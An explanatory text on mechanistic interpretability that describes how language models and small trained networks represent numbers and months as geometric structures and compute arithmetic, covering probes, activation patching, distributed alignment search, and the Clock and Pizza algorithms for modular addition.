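# Arithmetic and ordering as geometric transformations in language models

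## Entities, relations and operators inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given the question "What month is six months after August?", a good model answers February. The network represents months as vectors, which are lists of typically a few thousand numbers. One vector represents August near the start of the computation, and the network produces the answer February from another vector near the end. This section describes what happens to the August vector in between.

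Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, have found that language models tend to represent numbers on lines and helices, and weekdays and months on circles. But a model that represents months on a circle does not necessarily add months by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. We therefore need terms and methods that distinguish how a model represents concepts from how it computes with them.

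### The parts of a transformer

Llama, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix then maps each token to a fixed vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates.

Each token position carries a running total of the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Layers read from the stream through linear maps and write to it by addition, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Each of Llama's 32 layers contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP.

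Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

and adds the result to the stream. Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV matrix. The weights depend on the text; the matrix does not. If a head at the question mark puts nearly all its weight on "August", it adds $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{August}}$ to the stream at the question mark. That is a linear map acting on the vector of a month, which makes OV matrices the obvious first place to look for an operator. They have an equally obvious limit. The matrix is the same whether the question mentions six months or four, so a single head that attends only to "August" cannot give both answers.

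MLP neurons work within one position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the contribution of a plain neuron as $\phi(w_{in}\cdot x)\,w_{out}$. The neuron measures how far the stream points along one direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds that much of another direction. Llama's neurons are gated. Each has two reading directions and contributes

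$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{up}\cdot x)\,w_{down},$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones. The gain is a product of two readings. If one direction picks up the month and the other picks up the number of months to add, the neuron multiplies something about August by something about six. The formulas for adding angles, such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$, consist of exactly such products.

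At the last position the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit for "February" is also a sum, with one contribution from each head and neuron and one from the embedding. (This ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step before each block and before the unembedding, which most analyses treat as a constant factor.)

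### Entities, relations and operators

An entity is anything the model represents by a vector, such as the number 7, Friday or Paris. A relation is a rule that links one entity to another, such as "the day after" or "the capital of". An operator is a function that maps an entity's vector to the related entity's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) use similar terms in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They write a fact as a triple, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), and look for a function $R$ with $o \approx R(s)$, where $s$ and $o$ are the vectors of the subject and the object.

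"The vector of August" is a convenient shorthand, but it can be slightly misleading. The residual stream at the token "August" changes from layer to layer, and once attention heads have moved information about the month, later positions hold versions of it too. The definition of an operator must therefore specify the layer and token position of both its input and its output. Hernandez and colleagues take the input $s$ from an intermediate layer at the last token of the subject, and the output $o$ from the last layer, just before the model produces the answer, so the operator summarizes everything the network does in between.

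Arithmetic relations also come in families indexed by a number, whereas "the capital of" belongs to no such family. "Six months after" is one member of the family "$k$ months after". In $a+b$, the relation "plus $b$", from another such family, acts on $a$ (or, equally, "plus $a$" acts on $b$).

### Translation, general linear map, rotation

Translation, the simplest kind of operator, adds the same vector to every input. Suppose a model stores the number $n$ at the point $(2n, n)$. Then adding $(6, 3)$ performs "+3" on any number. For example, it moves 5, at $(10, 5)$, to 8, at $(16, 8)$. In the best-known example, which Ferrando and colleagues recount, the word vector for Madrid minus the vector for Spain plus the vector for France is close to the vector for Paris.

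A general linear map multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, and an affine map adds a fixed vector as well: $R(s) = Ws + b$. Affine maps can do something that translations cannot, which is to merge entities. Let the first coordinate stand for a musician's instrument and the second for everything else, with Miles Davis at $(3, 5)$ and Louis Armstrong at $(3, -2)$. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

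The map sends both men's vectors to $(3, 1)$, which can serve as the vector for "trumpet", whereas a translation would keep them seven units apart. Many factual relations are many-to-one in this way. Hernandez and colleagues found that affine maps reproduce about half of the 47 relations they tried.

Rotation turns vectors through an angle and keeps their length. Put month number $m$ at the angle $30m$ degrees on a circle of radius 1. August, the eighth month, sits at 240 degrees, which is the point $(-0.5, -0.87)$. "Three months after" is a quarter turn:

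$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.87\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is at 330 degrees, the angle for November. "Six months after" is a half turn, which flips the sign of both coordinates and gives February at $(0.5, 0.87)$.

No single translation adds six months correctly to every month. The vector from August to February is $(1, 1.73)$. Adding it to February should give August, but it gives $(1.5, 2.6)$, which is three times as far from the centre as any month.

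The kind of operator a relation needs depends on both the relation and the layout of the entities. If numbers lie on a line, "+3" is a translation, but if they lie on a circle of period $T$, with $n$ at $(\cos 2\pi n/T, \sin 2\pi n/T)$, it is a rotation through $3/T$ of a full turn. Elhage and colleagues observe that the sinusoidal codes some transformers use for token positions also behave this way, since multiplying a position's code by a rotation matrix shifts the position.

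### Four tests for a structured operator

A map from the vectors of one set of entities to those of another is easy to find. Four tests distinguish a structured operator from a map that merely fits the vectors.

1. Coverage: one map serves every item of the domain, including items that played no part in finding the map.
2. Composition: the maps of a family combine as the relations do, so that "+3" followed by "+4" equals "+7", and "−3" undoes "+3".
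3. Regularity: the map varies in a regular way with the amount.
4. Use: the model's answer depends on the map.

The most important part of the coverage test is the requirement that the map work on unseen items. In Llama, the twelve months are vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Twelve vectors in a space that large are almost certainly linearly independent, and a matrix can send linearly independent vectors to any targets. A matrix that reproduces "three months after" for all twelve months is therefore not evidence of anything, because another matrix would fit the months in a shuffled order equally well. Fitting the map on nine months and predicting the other three is a real test. Hernandez and colleagues do something similar. They build each map by averaging the derivative of the model's computation over eight examples, then score it on other subjects. Testing on unseen items matters less for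 a rotation in a known plane, because the angle is its only free parameter.

Applying one map after another tests whether their errors stay small or accumulate. If the maps for "+3" and "+4" were both exact on every month, applying them in sequence would always give the right month, but measured maps are only approximate. Chaining also requires that the output of one map be a valid input for the next. A map from an intermediate layer to the last layer cannot be chained this way, however accurate it is, because its output is encoded differently from its input.

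If the maps were exact, regularity would follow from composition, because "+7" would be "+1" applied seven times. In practice, regularity is worth measuring separately because it gives a quantitative prediction. If months sit on a circle, the angle should grow by 30 degrees per month; if numbers sit on a line, the length of the shift should grow in proportion to the amount. Someone who has measured "+1", "+2" and "+4" should be able to predict "+5" without measuring it. A model with an unrelated matrix for each amount would not allow this prediction, even if every matrix were accurate.

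Arithmetic and ordering are good places to look for structured operators, in large part because their relations compose and follow regular patterns, whereas "the capital of" does little of either.

### Why decoding is not use

The first three tests concern the geometry of vectors, and an experimenter can run them on stored activations. The use test is harder, and the most common tool in the field cannot perform it.

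A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's internal vectors. For instance, to check whether a language model represents a sum $n$ on a circle of period 10, researchers can train one linear probe to output $\cos(2\pi n/10)$ and another to output $\sin(2\pi n/10)$, then test both on new examples. Accurate outputs show that the vectors contain this information, but not that any later layer uses it.

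Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover a property from a model even when that property was useless for the model's training task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a further comparison, starting that architecture from random word vectors cut the accuracy to about 61%.

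In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information that a probe could find in BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured the effect on word prediction. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat the trivial guess. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining vectors. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, yet deleting that information left word prediction unchanged at 94%. Deleting coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut word prediction to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so the damage came mostly from losing the part-of-speech information. For grammatical dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was nearly as destructive,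 so that result shows little either way.

Probe results are harder to interpret in arithmetic because the quantities determine one another. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, give the example $23 \times 17 = 391$. The product of the units digits, 21, fixes both the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by reading the 21. The paper separates four claims that a good probe score does not distinguish: that one can decode a quantity, that its vectors form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this quantity and not to a related one, and that the output depends on it. Nearly every quantity was decodable, but of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing across three models, only 46 met the criteria for all four claims. These criteria are strict, and a quantity that is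 a function of a single other quantity, like the last digit here, was bound to fail the third.

### Ablation and patching

Showing that a network uses information it encodes requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes the effect on its answer. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network into states it never enters normally, and that later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

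Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another, instead of removing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's output with the stored one. If the model continues with "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark's location.

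For arithmetic, copying a whole vector often transfers too much information. If the base prompt is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", copying the whole vector at the last position can bring over the six along with October, and the model may answer April, the answer to the source prompt. Showing that the model stores the *month* somewhere in that vector requires copying the month alone, after which the model should answer December, two months after October.

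Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the part to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with a toy network. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. The input $(0,1)$ gives hidden values $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and $(1,1)$ gives $(0.60, 1.28)$. If the first hidden unit stored the first input, copying that unit from the $(1,1)$ run into the $(0,1)$ run would produce "true". But the copy gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees recovers $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. If the first coordinate is copied at this point and the result is rotated forward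 again, the units add up to 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network therefore stores its first input separately, along a direction that combines both hidden units.

In a real model nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1. The intervention replaces the base vector $h_b$ with

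$$h_b + R\,(R^{\top}h_s - R^{\top}h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the source vector, so that only $k$ coordinates change hands. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method, aptly, as activation patching in a transformed basis. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. In the months example, December counts as a hit, while June (no effect) and April (everything copied) both count as misses.

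A high IIA is much better evidence of use than a high probe accuracy. It still needs handling with care, for several reasons.

- The search can be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if one allows arbitrary nonlinear transformations in place of the rotation, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Linearity is what gives the score its meaning. Even linear searches can exploit accidents: Geiger and colleagues raised IIA above chance on an untrained random network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input.
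- The subspace may hold the ingredients and not the result. In a language-inference task Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA for a variable that seemed to encode whether one word entails another. It then came apart almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. A subspace that appears to hold $a+b$ might likewise hold $a$ and $b$ side by side.
- The swap can wake up a route the model does not normally use. Say the source vector is $(1,0)$ and the base vector is $(-1,0)$, no later layer reads the first coordinate, and the second could change the output but is zero in both runs. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ turns the base vector into $(0,1)$. The output changes, through a coordinate that carried nothing in either run. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in MLP layers of real models and consider the residual stream less prone to them. Other researchers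 dispute their reading.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) suggest also copying the whole vector, which involves no learning, as a baseline for these results. On a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single direction found by DAS moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final vector. They show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the answer in the opposite direction. The usual training objective favors such parts. When they trained DAS to match the whole-vector effect instead of maximizing the change, most of the excess disappeared. IIA tends to hide the problem because it measures whether the answer flips, not how far it moves.

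Finding where a model stores an entity does not show which operator the model applies to it. A high IIA for the month at some layer means that the model keeps the month there and relies on it, but the next step could be a rotation, a table lookup or something else. Testing the operator means applying it by hand, for example by rotating the stored August by 90 degrees and checking that the model continues as if the prompt had mentioned November. Hernandez and colleagues did the equivalent for factual relations. They ran their maps backwards to compute the change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change, and counted a success only when the model's top answer became "guitar".

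## Adding by rotation in small trained networks

### Numbers as vectors, operations as matrices

Operators are easiest to find in a system that has no other way to store relations. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) describes such a system, which gives every entity a vector and every relation a matrix. To answer "4, +3, ?", it multiplies the vector for 4 by the matrix for "+3" and picks the entity whose vector is nearest to the result. Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices together.

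The simplest test, the number problem, uses the numbers 0 to 9 and nine operations, from −4 to +4. Answers are modulo 10, so 9+3 is 2. A person can solve the problem on paper by placing each number $n$ on a circle at $36n$ degrees and treating "+$k$" as a rotation through $36k$ degrees. For example, 4 is at 144 degrees, and "+3" rotates it by 108 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7.

The system had to find its own solution from triplets such as (4, +3, 7). Training it simply to bring $Ra$ close to $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of the two numbers and $R$ is the matrix of the operation, does not work, because all the vectors can shrink to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximized, summed over the training triplets,

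$$\log \frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_{v} e^{-\lVert Ra-v\rVert^2}},$$

where $v$ runs over the vectors of all ten numbers. This rewards a result that is closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

With two-dimensional vectors and 70 of the 90 possible triplets for training, the system completed all 90 correctly. The ten numbers ended up evenly spaced on a circle, and the matrices were rotations, apart from a constant stretch. The angles, in degrees, were these:

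| | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution by hand | 36 | 72 | 108 | 144 |
| Learned solution | −108.02 | 144.02 | 35.98 | −71.97 |

The learned angles follow a rule, though they look scrambled. Applying "+1" twice turns a vector through −216.04 degrees, which is equivalent to 143.96 degrees and close to the learned angle for "+2", 144.02. Applying it three times gives 35.94, close to the 35.98 learned for "+3". The system placed the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, so counting from 0 up to 10 goes around three times instead of once. This number of turns is the *frequency* of the circle.

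These are very good operators by the tests of the previous section. They compose, and they vary regularly with the amount, to within a tenth of a degree. Coverage is a little weaker than it sounds, because every number and every operation appeared in the training triplets and only some of the combinations were new. The operators pass the test of use trivially, because the system was built to answer by matrix multiplication. A 2×2 matrix has four free entries and could have represented many other transformations, but each learned matrix is just a rotation and a stretch.

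*Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, a companion paper, drops the wrap-around and uses the numbers 1 to 50. The system arranged the numbers on a spiral, with the small ones near the centre. A matrix that rotates and stretches moves a number along such a spiral. After training on 330 of the 430 valid triplets, the system got all of them right. It also put the result of 49+3 at almost exactly the same point as 48+4 and 50+2, on the natural continuation of the spiral, although it had no entity for 52. When multiplications and divisions were added to the operations, the best two-dimensional solution found sent every product and quotient to the origin, but three dimensions were enough for all the operations.

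### A number that is also an operation

In *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, Sutskever and Hinton (2008) pointed out that the vector the system learned for 3 was, oddly, unrelated to the matrix it learned for "+3". Nothing it had learned about 3 as a number helped it work out what "+3" does.

Their remedy, matrix relational embedding, represents the numbers by matrices too. An operation can then be the input or output of another operation. A relation called "plus" takes 3 to "+3", so that

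$$M_{\text{plus}}M_3\approx M_{+3}, \qquad M_{+3}M_4\approx M_7.$$

The system was tested on arithmetic modulo 12, with 4×4 matrices and 24 operations. The operations were adding each number from 0 to 11 and multiplying by each of them, which gives 288 facts. With 30 facts held out, the system made no errors on them in any of five runs. It averaged 6.8 errors with 60 held out and 24 errors with 90 held out.

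The more telling experiment removed all twelve facts about one operation, such as "+4". The system could learn about "+4" only from statements like "plus takes 4 to +4" and "the inverse of +4 is +8". It then had to answer questions like "7, +4, ?". The average number of errors out of twelve ranged from 1.0 for "+1" to 3.6 for "+10", compared with about eleven for guessing. Individual runs ranged from no errors to eight.

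Their first attempt had done barely better than chance because the training objective only required $M_{\text{plus}}M_3$ to be closer to $M_{+3}$ than to any other matrix. The product could be close enough to identify "+3" as the answer but too far from $M_{+3}$ to give correct results when applied to a number, which is an example of the chaining problem, since the output of one step is used in the next. Adding a penalty on the distance itself fixed this.

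Sutskever and Hinton also showed that their system is equivalent to a neural network with units that multiply pairs of activities. Ordinary networks have no such units, but addition on a circle requires them or some substitute.

### Why adding two numbers takes a product

Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the angles of $a$ and $b$ on a circle. The operation "plus $b$" is the rotation

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\beta&-\sin\beta\\ \sin\beta&\cos\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\alpha+\beta)\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta)\end{pmatrix}.$$

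If $b$ is always 3, as in the number problem, the entries of the matrix are constants, and a single linear layer can store them. The entries are also the coordinates of the vector for $b$, with one sign changed. So when numbers are represented on a circle, the matrix for "+3" can be built from the vector for 3, which is the connection Sutskever and Hinton were missing.

But if $b$ is an input as well, the network has to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by the coordinates of $b$:

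$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

No linear map can turn the vectors for two hours into the vector for their sum, whether or not those vectors lie on a circle. Any linear function of a pair has the form $f(a)+g(b)$. Suppose such a function added hours on a 12-hour clock, with 12 counted as 0. The outputs for (0, 0) and (6, 6) would sum to $f(0)+g(0)+f(6)+g(6)$, and so would the outputs for (0, 6) and (6, 0). The first two outputs must both be the vector for 0, since 0+0 and 6+6 both give 0, and the other two must both be the vector for 6. The vectors for 0 and 6 would therefore have to be equal, which would make the two answers indistinguishable.

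Ordinary addition on a line needs only vector addition. If the network represents each number $n$ as $nu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector, then $au+bu=(a+b)u$. Addition that wraps around requires some nonlinear step that mixes the two inputs.

A transformer could compute the product of two values in a few ways. An attention head multiplies the information it takes from one number by an attention weight, which can depend on the other number. A gated neuron directly multiplies two values computed from its input. A plain ReLU neuron, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, doesn't multiply two such values, but a group of them can approximate the product. Most of the debate about small networks is over which of these methods they use.

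### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its input was "a b =", with a separate token for each number, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network had 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and quickly memorized them, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

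Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm the network had learned. Later papers call it the Clock algorithm, and researchers have since proposed that pretrained language models use it too.

1. The embedding places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_kn$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
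2. The attention and MLP layers multiply coordinates of $a$ and $b$ to form $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights multiply the cosine from step 2 by $\cos(w_kc)$ and the sine by $\sin(w_kc)$, then add the two results. By the formula for the cosine of a difference, the total is $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This step is linear, because both multipliers are fixed weights.
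4. The same weights add up the results for all the frequencies, which gives the logit of $c$.

If $a=100$ and $b=50$, the right answer is 37, because $150-113=37$. For $c=37$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine equals 1. The network therefore doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

Step 4 matters because a single cosine barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. A higher frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14\times 8=112$, one short of a full turn of 113. But at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but its cosine is negative at frequency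 52. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. With equal weights, they add up to 5 there and to about 1.4 for the answer that is off by 8.

It does not take many frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for $m$ randomly chosen frequencies with equal weights. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, provided that

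$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n=113$, an even chance ($\rho=0.5$) and a lead of a tenth of the maximum score ($\delta=0.1$), the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies will do. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with this design used three, four or five. The bound grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and McCracken and colleagues found the same slow growth when they trained networks on larger moduli.

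How does the network get its products? Part of the answer lies in attention. For a head working at frequency $w$, the attention weight on the first number is roughly

$$A=\tfrac12+\gamma(\cos wa-\cos wb),$$

up to a shift of the angles, with the remaining weight on the second number. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are what the head's OV matrix makes of the two numbers, the head writes

$$A\,v(a)+(1-A)\,v(b)=\tfrac12\big(v(a)+v(b)\big)+\gamma(\cos wa-\cos wb)\big(v(a)-v(b)\big).$$

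The last term contains products of a coordinate of $a$ and a coordinate of $b$, as the addition formula requires. Only two of the four heads contribute such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads have nearly opposite attention patterns, so their product terms cancel, and together they just add the two vectors. The MLP therefore produces the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

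The evidence for the algorithm as a whole is strong. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the main terms of the neurons' output were $44.6\cos wa\cos wb-43.6\sin wa\sin wb$, close to the formula, which has coefficients of equal size. The network also clearly passes the use test from the previous section. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss (the average negative log probability of the right answer) from about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

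There are at least two explanations of why the network learns to use circles without being explicitly trained to. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that a circle reduces the training loss almost as much as spreading the answers as far apart as possible, but with much smaller weights. For numbers modulo 97, spreading them that far apart would take 96 dimensions. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter, and that a representation respecting both facts must form a loop. They also trained a network on 80% of the pairs without penalizing large weights, and it still generalized perfectly, so the penalty cannot be the full explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since symmetry may limit the possible shapes and a preference for small weights may select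 the simplest.

The Clock can also multiply if the numbers go around the circle in a different order. Modulo 7, they can follow the powers of 3, which are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, their product is $3^6$, which is 1 (and 8 is 1 modulo 7). Earlier researchers found a mess of frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the mess came from arranging the numbers by size. Arranging them by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding angles.

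### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 using attention weights that could not depend on the input. Attention in these networks only adds the two input vectors, so the ReLU neurons have to do all the nonlinear computation. The networks still put the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but their logits did not fit the Clock formula.

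Zhong and colleagues proposed that these networks take the midpoint of the two vectors. By the standard formulas for sums of sines and cosines, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}2\right).$$

The midpoint points at half the angle of the sum, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 3 sit at 60 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint lies at 75 degrees. The midpoint of 12 and 5 also lies at 75 degrees, but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 7 lies at 255 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 5 on the clock, and their midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

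The network still has to turn 75 degrees and 255 degrees into 150, the place of 5. Doubling works for both, since twice 255 is 510, which is 150 after a full turn. And ReLU neurons can double an angle approximately, because

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, one of $x$ and one of $-x$. The approximation is exact at 0 and 45 degrees and off by about 0.17 halfway between. The resulting logit is

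$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

This is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is zero. On the 12-hour clock, 1+7, 2+8 and 3+9 have different answers, but all three midpoints are at the centre, so the midpoint contains no information about the sum. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the signal falls to under 3% of its full strength.

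Using several circles mostly solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures concentrated at particular values of $a-b$. Keeping three circles raised it to 91.4%. A standard transformer from the same study, which they classed as a Clock, reached 100% with three circles. The extra frequencies in the Pizza therefore sharpen the peak, as they do in the Clock, and also compensate at the values of $a-b$ where a single circle fails.

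The Pizza networks also had a neat backup. For a circle of frequency $w$ they had a partner circle of frequency $2w$. The midpoint on the partner circle is $\cos(w(a-b))$ times the vector at angle $w(a+b)$, so it already points along the right direction, up to sign, and needs no doubling. The network reads it with a minus sign, which gives

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

For numbers that are opposite on the main circle, the first factor is 1, so the backup is strongest where the main signal disappears. For equal numbers the factor is −1, so the backup counts against the right answer. This is expected from the argument about linear maps, since a purely linear readout can add some pairs correctly only by getting others wrong. The partner circles alone gave 16.7% accuracy, and using all six circles brought the network back to 100%.

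Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas. *Distance irrelevance* compares the spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same $a-b$ to its spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if $a-b$ determines the logit. Their Pizza example scored 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the vectors for $a$ and $b$. It was 99% for the Pizza and 33% for the Clock, which multiplies the inputs and so treats them differently. When they gradually replaced learned attention with constant attention, the switch from Clock to Pizza was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become Clocks.

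They also found many networks that were neither. About 34% of their one-layer transformers met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. All of them did modular addition perfectly, so although circles were common in these experiments, they are not the only solution.

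### One algorithm or two?

In 2025 two related papers challenged the division into Clocks and Pizzas. McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to individual neurons in multilayer perceptrons and in both kinds of transformer. In the first layer, nearly every neuron received the same kind of signal, a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$:

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\psi).$$

The neuron's phases, $\phi$ and $\psi$, set where its two waves peak. This expression contains no product, even in the networks that Zhong and colleagues called Clocks.

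This sounds like a contradiction of Nanda and colleagues, who had found products in most neurons. But they had fitted the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, and a ReLU applied to a sum of waves creates products. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a short proof of how well this works. Give each neuron random phases, and let it contribute to the logit of $c$ with weight $\cos(wc+\phi+\psi)$. Averaged over many neurons, the total comes to

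$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is exactly the Clock's logit. The individual neurons are crude, but their errors cancel. Trained networks can come close to these conditions: *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that each of 512 neurons in a two-layer network had a single frequency, and that the phases within each frequency group were spread evenly.

The proof assumes that $\phi$ and $\psi$ are independent. If they are equal in every neuron, the same calculation gives

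$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is the Pizza's logit. So one kind of neuron can produce either formula, depending on how its two phases relate. This also fills a gap in the original Pizza account. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle only by running it on every possible input, without explaining how.

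Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, derived a test from the relation between phases. They proved that if the phases are equal, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency form a flat disc, the set of midpoints in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, a surface in four dimensions that keeps the circle of $a$ and the circle of $b$ separate. Neither shape is the single circle of $a+b$ that Zhong and colleagues expected in a Clock.

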